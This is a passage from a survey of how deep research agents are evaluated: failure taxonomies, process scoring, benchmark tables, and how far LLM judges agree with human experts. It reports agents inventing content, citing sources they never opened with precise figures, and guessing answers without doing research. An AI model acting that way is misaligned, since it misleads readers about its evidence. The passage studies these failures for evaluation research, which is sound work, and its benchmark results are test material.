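Bosse and colleagues read many traces from Deep Research Bench and drew up a list of 15 failure types:

- *Thoughts* (six types), such as trusting a poor source, drawing a wrong inference or returning to an approach that has already failed.
- *Actions* (six types), such as repeating a search or using a tool incorrectly.
- *Observations* (three types): a blocked page, garbled text or a missing page.

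The next test was whether o3 could find these failures. When asked to list any problems in a trace, it raised many false alarms and missed most of the real failures. It did much better when it checked one step for one type of failure at a time, but this cost more than running the original agents.

Even then, the team trusted the results for only three types, all of them actions: inventing a detail in a search or other tool call, repeating a call, and forgetting information that would have improved the call. Step 31 of the grocery run would probably count as forgetting. The team didn't trust the other results because some types were hard to tell apart, o3 sometimes misclassified them, and the thoughts of reasoning models weren't available to check.

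These are the shares of steps with each failure, from 16 to 32 traces per model in 2025:

| Model | Invented detail | Repeated call | Forgotten information | Steps per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 15.9% | 4.4% | 11.5% | 4.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.1% | 19.8% | 9.0% | 10.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 1.9% | 29.3% | 35.6% | 13.1 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 3.9% | 10.7% | 16.2% | 10.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with thinking | 1.4% | 23.6% | 11.1% | 10.8 |
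| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without thinking | 1.4% | 17.5% | 17.1% | 14.4 |

Per-step rates favour agents that give up early. DeepSeek R1 and Claude with thinking forgot information at about the same rate, but R1 had less information to remember because it took only four steps per run.

Bosse and colleagues also used the three failures to predict task scores. Forgetting was the strongest predictor (p = 0.014), followed by invented details (p = 0.055), while repeated calls predicted almost nothing (p = 0.626). The three together explained only 9 percent of the variation in scores, or 13 percent on data held back for testing. The other 12 failure types and the difficulty of the tasks could account for much of the rest. Hard tasks may cause both forgetting and low scores, so the result doesn't show that forgetting lowers scores. To test whether it does, researchers would have to correct a mistake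 partway through a run and let the agent continue.

Some of the worst mistakes the team found by hand fall outside the three types. In one run, o3 wrote that the data it needed didn't exist and guessed the answer without doing any research. In another, it accepted a poor source when a much better one was second in its search results. Bosse and colleagues estimate that wrongly accepting something as the answer caused 5 to 10 percent of the best models' failures.

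### FINDER and the DEFT failure types

Zhang, Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?*, analysed failures on a larger scale. The team, at the phone maker OPPO, first built a benchmark called FINDER. Seven experts took the 100 tasks from USTC's DeepResearch Bench and added requirements such as length and format. For example, a one-line question about why people accept misinformation became a request for a paper of at least 6,000 words with 30 peer-reviewed references. Each task has three to five checklist items, for a total of 419.

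The checklist and RACE sometimes rank systems very differently, and the scores alone don't show why. Alibaba's Tongyi DeepResearch had the lowest RACE score (30.1) and Gemini's product had the highest (51.0), but Tongyi met more of the checklist items (67.5 percent versus 63.0 percent).

The team used about 1,000 reports to develop DEFT, a classification of failures, in four stages:

1. Five language models examined the output of nine agents and named the faults they found, with the help of a written failure analysis for each case.
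2. The team merged similar faults and dropped rare ones, which left 51.
3. People and models grouped these into 14 types over three rounds. In each round, three experts labelled a sample independently and then discussed their disagreements.
4. The team sorted the types into three groups. A check on 36 cases from two other agents produced no new types.

The percentages below are shares of all the failures found, so they don't show how many reports had each one:

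| Group | Failure | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning (28.1%) | Shallow analysis | 11.09% |
| | Misunderstood request | 10.55% |
| | Plan not adapted to new circumstances | 5.60% |
| | Too few aspects considered | 0.90% |
| Retrieval (33.1%) | Too little outside information | 16.30% |
| | No verification of sources or data | 8.72% |
| | Inconsistent combination of sources | 2.91% |
| | Sources presented without regard to reliability or the user's needs | 2.91% |
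| | Available information not used properly | 2.26% |
| Generation (38.8%) | Plausible but invented content | 18.95% |
| | Wrong style or format | 10.73% |
| | Vague or overconfident claims | 4.31% |
| | Repetition and padding | 2.51% |
| | Poor structure | 2.26% |

DEFT groups failures by stage of research, but it infers them largely from finished reports. Its case studies often offer hypotheses about the process rather than observations of it, such as that a problem "may arise from" some weakness in the model.

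One case resembles the grocery run. Gemini's product had to estimate the market for the carbon strips that carry current to metro trains. It assumed that trains need new strips about six times a year, a figure from a 2017 report on high-speed rail. It had also found a 2023 paper on abnormal strip wear on a metro line in Guangzhou, but didn't use it for the estimate. (A paper on abnormal wear may not have contained a normal replacement rate, so this could have been a reasonable choice.)

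The team could spot this only because the agent cited the paper elsewhere in its report. In the grocery run, the report doesn't mention the government page, so someone reading only the report would probably conclude that the agent had gathered too little information. The 2.26 percent for information not used properly is therefore probably too low, and some of the missing cases may be in the 16.30 percent for too little outside information.

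Labels for the most common type, invented content, can also be wrong. In a sample failure analysis, Gemini 2.5 Pro classified an agent's mentions of "future events" in July 2025 and of a feature called Bases in the note-taking program Obsidian as made up. But July 2025 was months before the study came out, and Obsidian did release Bases that year. The experts may have caught such mistakes in the cases they checked, but they labelled only small samples.

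### Process and outcome in MiroEval

*MiroEval* (Ye, Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) scores the process directly. It has 100 tasks, 30 of which include images, spreadsheets or other files. Each system gets three scores: *synthesis*, the quality of the report; *factuality*, the share of statements that a fact-checking agent marks as correct; and *process*.

To score the process, a language model breaks the trace into steps and extracts its main findings. GPT-5.2 then judges two things, which count equally in the published scores:

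- *Research quality*: how widely and deeply the agent searched, whether it refined its conclusions, how critically it treated sources, and how much effort it wasted.
- *Match with the report*: whether the findings reached the report, whether the trace supports the report's conclusions, and whether the agent dealt with contradictions.

These are some of the scores on the 70 text-only tasks, from reports that the team collected in March 2026:

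| System | Synthesis | Factuality | Process | Research quality | Match with the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiroThinker-H1 | 76.7 | 81.1 | 74.7 | 70.4 | 78.9 |
| OpenAI | 73.8 | 83.3 | 73.1 | 72.0 | 74.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.2 | 71.3 | 67.1 | 68.2 | 66.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 67.3 | 69.8 | 66.0 | 64.8 | 67.2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 75.7 | 65.4 | 64.2 | 65.8 | 62.6 |
| Manus 1.6 Max | 55.4 | 72.6 | 64.2 | 60.8 | 67.6 |
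| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 60.0 | 73.1 | 61.1 | 70.2 | 52.1 |
| Doubao | 64.2 | 64.9 | 53.1 | 53.9 | 52.2 |

Qwen's research was almost as good as MiroThinker-H1's, but its reports were much weaker. It had the lowest score of all 13 systems for getting its findings into the report (59.6), so better searching alone probably wouldn't help it much. Synthesis and factuality scores can't reveal this kind of problem.

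Every system scored lower when the judge worked in the other direction and looked for the report's conclusions in the trace. MiroThinker-H1 scored highest, at 63.3, and Doubao lowest, at 36.8. Some of the conclusions missing from the trace may be invented, but others may come from reasoning that the system didn't record.

Ye and colleagues report a correlation of 0.88 between the process score and the combined score for synthesis and factuality, and call process a reliable predictor of the outcome. The evidence is weaker than this figure suggests, because even if the 13 systems were independent, the 95 percent confidence interval would be about 0.64 to 0.96. They aren't fully independent, since three are versions of MiroThinker, made by the company behind the benchmark.

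Those three and OpenAI's product have the four highest scores on both measures. In the published averages, the two measures have a correlation of about 0.86 across all 13 systems, but only 0.61 across the other nine. Some drop is normal when the range of scores narrows, but the link is looser among the weaker systems. Half of the process score also depends on the report. Research quality alone has a correlation of about 0.78 with the outcome.

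A correlation like this can show that systems with better process scores tend to produce better reports. It can't show that improving the process would improve the reports, because a stronger language model might improve both. It also doesn't show that a good trace predicts a good report on a particular task, which the grocery manager would want to know. To find that out, the team would have to compare many runs by the same system.

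### Tool failures and research failures

In their 2026 error analysis, Yu and colleagues separate failures to operate tools or open pages from failures of search and synthesis.

The team first checked every step that the model MiroThinker-30B took on four sets of search questions. GPT-5 served as the judge, helped by software that extracted each tool call. In the table, access failures are pages that blocked the agent, didn't exist or had unreadable content:

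| Question set | Steps with access failures | Steps with tool, query or other errors | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 8.5% | 16.4% | 17% |
| BrowseComp-ZH (Chinese) | 7.2% | 14.0% | 42% |
| GAIA (text only) | 3.0% | 69.1% | 63% |
| XBench-DS (Chinese) | 6.5% | 30.7% | 73% |

Errors in these steps don't reliably predict whether the final answer is correct. On GAIA, 72 percent of steps had an error, but the agent answered 63 percent of the questions correctly. Many of these errors were easy to recover from, such as typing a web address into a search engine instead of opening the page. On BrowseComp, there were far fewer errors per step but accuracy was much lower, presumably because the questions are harder.

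For failures of search, the judge examined whole runs. These are the numbers of runs with each failure out of 100, and one run can have several:

| | BrowseComp: MiroThinker | BrowseComp: GPT-5 mini | XBench-DS: MiroThinker | XBench-DS: GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored evidence it had found | 12 | 2 | 18 | 2 |
| Relied on search snippets | 17 | 20 | 3 | 0 |
| Stopped too early | 4 | 20 | 1 | 75 |
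| Followed irrelevant pages | 9 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Used poor queries | 47 | 41 | 4 | 3 |
| No failure | 17 | 14 | 72 | 19 |
| Correct answer | 17 | 15 | 73 | 41 |

The first row describes the grocery agent's mistake, which Yu and colleagues call "observation neglect". MiroThinker made it much more often than GPT-5 mini, which tended to stop too early. On XBench-DS, GPT-5 mini answered 41 questions correctly but had only 19 runs without a failure, so at least 22 correct answers came from runs that the judge considered flawed.

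Yu and colleagues cite the close relationship between failure-free runs and correct answers as support for their failure categories. MiroThinker's rates for the two differ by at most three points on all four question sets. But the judge's instructions include the correct answer and define success partly as finding information that matches it, so the judge may simply be looking for faults in runs that ended in a wrong answer.

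The team also examined 100 reports from each of two open-source agents on the tasks from DeepResearch Bench:

| | Open Deep Research, with GPT-5 | Step-DeepResearch, with Step-3.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Drifted from the request | 51 | 7 |
| Made claims its sources didn't support | 25 | 80 |
| Ignored contradictions or relied too much on one source | 10 | 23 |
| No failure | 44 | 13 |
| RACE score | 0.536 | 0.480 |

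The agents have fairly similar RACE scores but need different fixes. Open Deep Research scored higher overall than the reference reports, although more than half of its runs had a failure.

In one run, an agent had to assess whether an airport with 500,000 passengers a year could benefit its region. It failed to open several reports but cited them anyway, with precise figures such as 18,377 jobs at one airport. It also gave direct spending at Rapid City's airport as $153 million without mentioning that a search result had put it at $295 million. The trace shows the failure to open the reports, which the agent should have disclosed, but a reader of the finished report would see only ordinary citations.

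### Hidden traces and unreliable readings

Trace-based scoring works only if researchers can see the trace. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't suit closed systems that hide their intermediate steps. Commercial products may show only a summary or a list of pages. A product that records less could get a lower score for traceability even if its research was just as careful.

Long traces are also hard to judge. In *CatchBench* (2026), eleven language models had to identify the decisive mistake in each of 126 failed runs. Eight of them, including the strongest, were right 33 to 45 percent of the time. The runs averaged fewer than nine steps, compared with 47 for MiroThinker on BrowseComp. The test cut long steps to 1,500 characters, which may have removed some evidence, but a judge reading a much longer trace will often have to work from extracts too.

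Finally, an agent's written reasoning may not give the real reason for its decision. The grocery agent might write that it chose a cost estimate because the source was official, when it would have chosen whichever estimate came first. Reading the trace more carefully wouldn't reveal this, but researchers could test for it by rerunning the step several times with the sources reordered and checking whether the agent still chose the official estimate.

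## How well automated scores match human judgement

LLM judges produce most of the scores for research reports, so benchmark makers usually test the judges against people. They ask people which of two reports on the same task is better and count how often that report also gets the higher automated score. Automated scores can agree well with people's judgements of whole systems but poorly with their judgements of single reports.

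### Ranking systems and ranking single reports

Suppose three agents each answer four of the grocery manager's questions. A person and an automated scorer both rate every report from 0 to 10:

| Question | Person: Agent 1 | Person: Agent 2 | Person: Agent 3 | Scorer: Agent 1 | Scorer: Agent 2 | Scorer: Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery costs | 8 | 6 | 4 | 9 | 5 | 7 |
| Customer demand | 7 | 7 | 5 | 8 | 6 | 7 |
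| Rivals' fees | 9 | 5 | 6 | 9 | 7 | 4 |
| Pick-up | 6 | 8 | 3 | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| Average | 7.5 | 6.5 | 4.5 | 8.0 | 6.5 | 6.25 |

*System-level agreement* is perfect because both sets of averages put Agent 1 first and Agent 3 last. *Report-level agreement* is much weaker. Each question has three pairs of reports, and the scorer matches the person on only 7 of the 12 pairs (58 percent). Averaging hides most of these errors. The scores would help a developer choose an agent, but a manager who used them to choose between Agent 1's and Agent 3's reports on pick-up would choose the wrong one.

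*Kendall's tau* measures how similar two rankings are, from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. Without ties, it is the number of pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the number in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Tau is (3 − 0) / 3 = 1 for the three agents' averages and (2 − 1) / 3 = 0.33 for the three reports on delivery costs.

On customer demand, the person rated two reports equally but the scorer didn't. A version called tau-b allows for such ties:

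tau-b = (same − opposite) / √((same + opposite + tied only by the scorer) × (same + opposite + tied only by the person))

For that question, one pair is in the same order, one is in the opposite order, and only the person tied the third, so tau-b is (1 − 1) / √(2 × 3) = 0. The average over the four questions is 0.25.

Simple agreement percentages usually count it as a full disagreement when one person calls a tie and the other picks a winner, which can make people look more divided than they are. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), people compared research ideas written by AI. Two people gave the same verdict 44 percent of the time and picked opposite winners 10 percent of the time. In the other 46 percent, one called a tie and the other picked a winner.

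*Cohen's kappa* corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), two annotators compared 400 pairs of short answers and gave the same verdict on 66.5 percent. Their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.48. This implies a chance agreement of about 35 percent, since (0.665 − 0.353) / (1 − 0.353) = 0.48. The same correction explains why DRBench's judge had a much lower kappa than its raw agreement with people might suggest.

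### ScholarQA-CS2 and its four measures

The most thorough study of these questions comes from the Allen Institute for AI, a research institute in Seattle. Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, tested the institute's own benchmark, ScholarQA-CS2, which has 100 test questions and 100 development questions in computer science. Its score is the average of four measures:

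- *Answer recall*: the share of necessary points that the report covers.
- *Answer relevance*: the share of paragraphs that directly address the question.
- *Citation precision*, with partial support counted as support.
- *Citation recall* in its stricter form, which counts only claims that their citations fully support.

Gemini 2.5 Flash is the judge, and Claude Opus 4 compiles the list of necessary points by pooling and merging candidates. When experts compared lists for the same questions, the automated lists won 70 percent of their comparisons and lists written by people won 28 percent of theirs.

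Hwang and colleagues hired five experts, four of them with doctorates, and asked for their judgements in three settings:

| Setting | Questions | What the experts judged | Pairs of reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall preference | Assigned at random | Which report they preferred | 600 |
| Near-expert | Chosen by the experts from topics in or near their field | Each of the four measures, then overall preference | 60 |
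| Deep-expert | Written by the experts about subjects they knew intimately | Each of the four measures, then overall preference | 75 |

In the first setting, two experts each read three reports on a question and gave them gold, silver and bronze medals, with ties allowed. This took each expert 45 to 50 minutes per question. Three reports form three pairs, so the 200 questions produced 600 comparisons. The automated scores seldom tied exactly, so the team counted close scores as ties and set the threshold to produce about as many ties as the experts did.

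| | All comparisons | Comparisons on which the experts agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' agreement with each other | 55.0% | 100% |
| Score's agreement with experts | 51.6% | 62.4% |
| Tau-b for six systems | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Tau-b for five systems, without Elicit | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Tau-b for single reports | 0.25 | 0.36 |

The score matched the experts' verdicts almost as often as the experts agreed with each other. However, when both experts gave the same verdict, the score still differed from it 38 percent of the time, so disagreement between the experts can't explain all of the score's errors.

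Ties account for much of the disagreement between experts. Hwang and colleagues report that agreement rises from 55.0 to 82.9 percent if comparisons that only one expert called a tie get half credit. Half credit can't produce that increase, because even giving it to all the remaining 45 percent of comparisons would bring the total to only 77.5 percent. Full credit would fit the figure, and would mean that the experts chose opposite winners about 17 percent of the time.

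### How one system lowered the correlation

The six systems included two agents from the Allen Institute, products from OpenAI and Perplexity, the research assistant Elicit, and STORM, which writes articles in the style of Wikipedia. The final rankings differed most on Elicit:

| System | Experts' rank | Score's rank |
|---|---|---|
| Allen Institute, main agent | 1 | 1 |
| Allen Institute, smaller agent | 2 | 3 |
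| OpenAI Deep Research | 3 | 5 |
| STORM | 4 | 4 |
| Elicit | 5 | 2 |
| Perplexity | 6 | 6 |

The two rankings disagree on 4 of the 15 pairs of systems, and 3 of those involve Elicit. Kendall's tau is therefore (11 − 4) / 15 = 0.47, or (9 − 1) / 10 = 0.80 without Elicit. The published figures of 0.40 and 0.70 are a little lower, possibly because the team averaged separate results for the two sets of questions.

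The experts may have marked Elicit down because Hwang's team converted all the reports to one format, which changed how Elicit's looked. People who checked Elicit's claims often found them confusing. Still, dropping the worst case will improve almost any correlation, so 0.40, which includes Elicit, is the safer figure.

Agreement also depends on how different the systems are. ScholarQA-CS2's score agreed with the experts 83.7 percent of the time when comparing the top and bottom systems, the institute's main agent and Perplexity, but only 43.4 percent of the time when comparing the institute's two agents, which were close in quality. RACE's 71 percent agreement with experts was measured on four other agents, so it doesn't show that RACE is a better scorer than ScholarQA-CS2.

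Changing the judge model had little effect. Agreement on single comparisons ranged from 51.5 to 57.1 percent with judges such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1.

### What changed with deeper expertise

The two smaller settings tested whether each measure captures what it is supposed to. These are some of the agreement rates:

| Experts' judgement | Automated measure | Near-expert | Deep-expert |
|---|---|---|---|
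| Overall preference | Overall score | 65.0% | 57.3% |
| Overall preference | Answer recall | 25.0% | 25.3% |
| Answer recall | Answer recall | 58.3% | 60.0% |
| Overall preference | Answer relevance | 31.7% | 22.7% |
| Answer relevance | Answer relevance | 43.3% | 54.7% |

Answer recall seems to barely predict which report an expert will prefer, but it matches experts' ratings of how fully a report covers the answer much better. A benchmark maker who asks only for overall preferences could therefore discard a reasonably good measure of coverage.

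Agreement on the overall score was 7.7 points lower when experts judged questions from their own research. Hwang and colleagues conclude that an LLM judge's ratings are more like those of someone who knows the general field than those of a specialist in the exact topic. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. With 60 and 75 pairs in the two settings, the difference is smaller than its standard error of about 8 points. The questions also differed between the settings, and a system called Falcon replaced Elicit in the second.

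A follow-up gives better evidence that expertise matters. The experts reviewed 151 cases where they had disagreed with the judge about a passage's relevance. In both settings, they kept their own answer about 16 percent of the time. Near-experts were more likely to switch to the judge's answer, while deep experts more often called the difference subjective (p = 0.004). So people who see an LLM's reasoning before labelling a report may agree with it partly because they know less about the topic.

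### CompareDR's test against human preferences

CompareDR, the benchmark by Wu and colleagues, adds direct comparisons between reports to the usual checklist. It has 40 tasks, half in Chinese and half in English, taken from DeepResearch Bench, DeepResearch Bench II and ResearchRubrics. Nine systems each answered all of them, which gave 360 reports. The scoring has four steps:

1. *Single reports.* An LLM judge, GPT-5.5, rates each report from 1 to 5 on criteria such as whether a market estimate states its assumptions. There are 776 of these criteria.
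2. *Pairs.* The judge compares reports on another 323 criteria, mostly about reasoning, synthesis and readability. It does so twice, with the order reversed the second time.
3. *Verification.* The judge takes the fact-checking software's findings into account.
4. *Total.* Responsiveness to the task and evidence each count for 30 percent, and insight and readability for 20 percent each.

For the human test, a reviewer compared 80 pairs of reports without knowing which system wrote them:

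| Method | Agreement with the reviewer | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| CompareDR's full method | 86.25% | 0.746 |
| GPT-5.5 comparing the two reports directly | 83.75% | 0.709 |
| OpenRS, which writes new criteria for each pair | 78.75% | 0.634 |
| The source benchmarks' own methods | 63.75% | 0.368 |

The full method matched 69 verdicts and the plain judge matched 67. The 95 percent interval for the difference runs from −3.75 to 8.75 points, so the plain judge could be just as good at predicting preferences. CompareDR's extra steps may still be useful because they show which passages and criteria led to a verdict.

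The source benchmarks' methods did clearly worse. This may be partly because they score each report separately instead of comparing the two, and partly because some of them used an older judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro.

CompareDR's 86.25 percent agreement with human judgement is based on one person, a member of the project team. Nobody else judged the same pairs, so we can't tell how often a second reviewer would have agreed. The sample also included pairs whose automated scores were far apart, which are probably easier to judge. The result therefore doesn't show that CompareDR's method is more accurate than ScholarQA-CS2's.

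The reviewer called seven pairs ties, and the method called none of them ties. It chose the same winner as the reviewer in 69 of the other 73 pairs, or 95 percent. The method is good enough to find the better report when there is one, but it might lead the manager to think one report is better when either would do.

Agreement on evidence quality was also weak, at 58.75 percent, compared with 78.75 percent on reasoning. Removing the verification findings left overall agreement at 86.25 percent.

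Verification still found real problems. One report on removing alcohol from wine described a machine called a spinning cone column but cited a study of a different technology, and this finding lowered one of the report's evidence scores from 4 to 3. Such errors may rarely decide which of two reports is better overall. Or the reviewer, who received the reports and definitions of the qualities to judge, may not have looked up the sources and so couldn't favour a method that did.

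### Whether scores respond to edits

Wu and colleagues also tested whether scores change when a report gets better or worse. They planned three revisions of 40 reports: one improvement, one deterioration and one change that left the quality the same. An AI agent made the edits, and people confirmed the results. The table shows how many of 119 revisions each method classified correctly:

| Method | Better (40) | Worse (40) | Same (39) | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
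|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompareDR's full method | 32 | 19 | 26 | 64.7% | 64.2% |
| The same criteria, scoring each report alone | 6 | 14 | 29 | 41.2% | 37.8% |
| RACE | 12 | 20 | 17 | 41.2% | 40.8% |
| The source benchmarks' own methods | 21 | 16 | 6 | 36.1% | 34.1% |

Guessing would get about a third right, so RACE did only slightly better than chance. It was marginally better than CompareDR at detecting deterioration but missed 28 of the 40 improvements. The four agents in RACE's original human study differed by much more than one round of editing, which helps to explain how RACE can rank agents well while often scoring single reports wrongly.

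CompareDR has an advantage in this test because its judge compares the original and the revision directly, while RACE compares each with a third report. The researchers also chose each method's cutoff between "same" and "different" using the same 119 revisions they tested it on, so all the figures are probably a little too high. The edits mostly changed the analysis and presentation rather than the facts, so the test doesn't show whether any method would detect a new false claim.

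### CompareDR's ranking

These are the scores for the nine systems in November 2026:

| System | Model | Total | Evidence | Reasoning | Readability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Deep Research | GPT-6 | 83.08 | 86.09 | 74.83 | 72.35 |
| LongCat-DeepResearch | LongCat | 82.62 | 83.60 | 82.64 | 66.61 |
| Kimi Researcher | Kimi K3 | 78.86 | 76.55 | 70.19 | 74.52 |
| Claude Research | Claude Opus 5 | 66.93 | 69.58 | 52.03 | 45.33 |
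| MiniMax Agent | MiniMax M3 | 64.46 | 60.85 | 47.33 | 57.63 |
| GPT Researcher | GPT-5.5 | 58.96 | 59.11 | 36.35 | 46.30 |
| DuMate Deep Research | Undisclosed | 56.06 | 50.24 | 35.08 | 44.05 |
| Gemini Deep Research | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 51.22 | 46.11 | 35.51 | 33.42 |
| Qwen Deep Research | Qwen 3.8 Max | 38.45 | 39.60 | 16.05 | 12.44 |

LongCat, the second-placed system, comes from Meituan, where most of the CompareDR team works, and several of the researchers also worked on LongCat. The human test is only indirect evidence for LongCat's place, because it used an earlier set of reports from seven systems. In that set, LongCat scored only 68.77, with 32.99 for readability, and finished just ahead of Claude. The newer LongCat reports evidently score much higher with CompareDR's judge, but no human preference data confirms the improvement.

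The ranking also depends on the judge. Wu's team had two other models score four of the systems on 20 tasks. DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash produced the same order as GPT-5.5, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's ranking had a correlation of only 0.4 with GPT-5.5's. With four systems, moving one by two places is enough to lower the correlation to 0.4. That seems to be what happened, as Gemini put LongCat, Meituan's system, above both OpenAI and Claude. The choice of GPT-5.5 as judge therefore didn't help LongCat. The gap of 0.46 points between the top two is too small to show which is better, but Qwen's last place looks secure.

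### Scoring reports singly or in pairs

Other studies also find that judges do better when they compare reports. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (Liu, Zhong et al., 2026) tested judges on reports of similar length. They picked the better report about 25 points more often when they read both together than when they scored each one alone. The separate scores clustered at 80 and 85 out of 100, so many reports tied.

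However, the correct answers in that test came partly from RACE and partly from another benchmark's rubric scores. People only removed cases they completely disagreed with. The test therefore measures agreement with other automated methods as much as with people.

Detailed criteria can bring single scores closer to human judgement. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested eight LLM judges on reports from DeepResearch Bench. Their average agreement with human labels rose from 55 to 71 percent when they also received a rubric. On a newer set of 640 reports, it rose only from 42 to 48 percent.

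*Overview of the NTCIR-19 Automatic Evaluation of LLMs 2 (AEOLLM-2) Task* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition that used those 640 reports. The winning entry scored each report separately, one criterion at a time. It matched human labels on 77.96 percent of pairs, with an average tau-b of 0.56 within questions. The organisers had deliberately created some of the differences in quality between reports by using four versions of each prompt.

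The winner agreed less with human judgements on instruction following (63.5 percent) and readability (63.4 percent). For every quality except readability, people started from an LLM's preliminary scores and corrected them, which may have raised agreement with automated judges. But it can't have helped much on instruction following, where agreement was about as low as on readability.

### Order, length and model family

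Some AI judges are much more affected than others by the order of the two responses they compare. In Wu and colleagues' tests on 20 tasks, swapping the order of the reports made GPT-5.5 pick a different winner in 6.3 percent of comparisons and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 15.3 percent. The rate was 55.4 percent for the four older open models that Awuni and colleagues tested on short answers. Choosing at random would give 50 percent, so those models were often choosing by position instead of content.

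Running the judge in both orders and averaging the results removes this preference, but it also turns every reversed verdict into a tie, even when the judge had a real preference. The order of the criteria can matter too. The winning team in the NTCIR competition found that reversing the list changed scores far more than rerunning the judge did, so it averaged the scores from both orders.

The evidence is mixed on whether automated judges favour longer answers. *DEER* found almost no correlation between length and quality scores across 800 reports. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) found that Gemma and Qwen strongly preferred longer answers to scientific questions, while researchers showed no clear preference. The difference may come from the scoring instructions, since DEER's judge uses detailed criteria, while Gemma and Qwen were only asked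 to pick the better answer.

An automated judge can also overrate a long report that covers the wrong material well. Chen and colleagues describe a question about simulating an electric field when a molecule's orientation is uncertain. The report was about 12,000 tokens long, mostly on general simulation methods, with only a few sentences on the uncertain orientation. The judge gave it 9.26 out of 10, and people gave it 5.87.

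Bias towards a model's own family is harder to measure, because a judge may prefer its family's answers because they are better. Awuni and colleagues therefore keep the answers the same and change the judge. Yi models gave Yi's answers 49.7 percent of the available support, while judges from three other families gave them 42.1 percent. Yi's answers were the weakest of the four, so simply comparing Yi's ratings of its own answers with its ratings of its rivals' answers showed no bias. All four families favoured their own answers, by 3.4 to 8.4 points.

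In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a test on medical questions, hiding the models' names removed only about 8 percent of the bias. Judges seem to favour text that resembles what they would generate. Neither study used deep research reports, so the size of the effect on them is uncertain. But when an OpenAI model is the judge, a half-point lead for an OpenAI product may partly reflect this bias.

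### When readers can't check every claim

All these tests treat human preference as the correct answer. That is reasonable for readability or usefulness, since people will read the report, but much less so for accuracy, because few readers will open every source.

*Search Arena* (2025) examined votes by users who compared answers from web-searching chatbots. Citations that supported their claims made users more likely to prefer an answer (a coefficient of 0.29), but irrelevant citations had almost the same effect (0.27). Citations that contradicted the claims had no significant effect. A judge trained to match these votes could learn to reward citations whether or not they support the answer's claims.

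Readers who can check the sources may behave differently. In one dataset that Hou and colleagues analysed, 102 researchers with access to the cited papers preferred answers that drew on a wider range of sources but had fewer citations overall. The questions and users differed from Search Arena's, so access to the papers may not fully explain the difference. Even experts miss false claims, as they did in DeepFact's hidden tests.

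Suppose the grocery manager prefers a clear, confident report that plans to use self-employed drivers, while an automated judge that takes the new law into account gives a higher score to a duller report that rules this out. The judge would be right, but the disagreement would lower its measured accuracy, because it could agree perfectly with readers only by repeating their mistakes.

Benchmark makers could reduce this problem by showing people fact-check results before asking for their preference, or by testing accuracy separately against verified claims. Neither would produce a single correct ranking, because people judge reports by different criteria. Hwang and colleagues found that one expert's preferences mostly followed relevance and coverage, while another cared more about whether citations supported the claims. A manager who has to defend the delivery plan to the board might also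 put citations first, while a colleague looking for ideas might care more about relevance and coverage.
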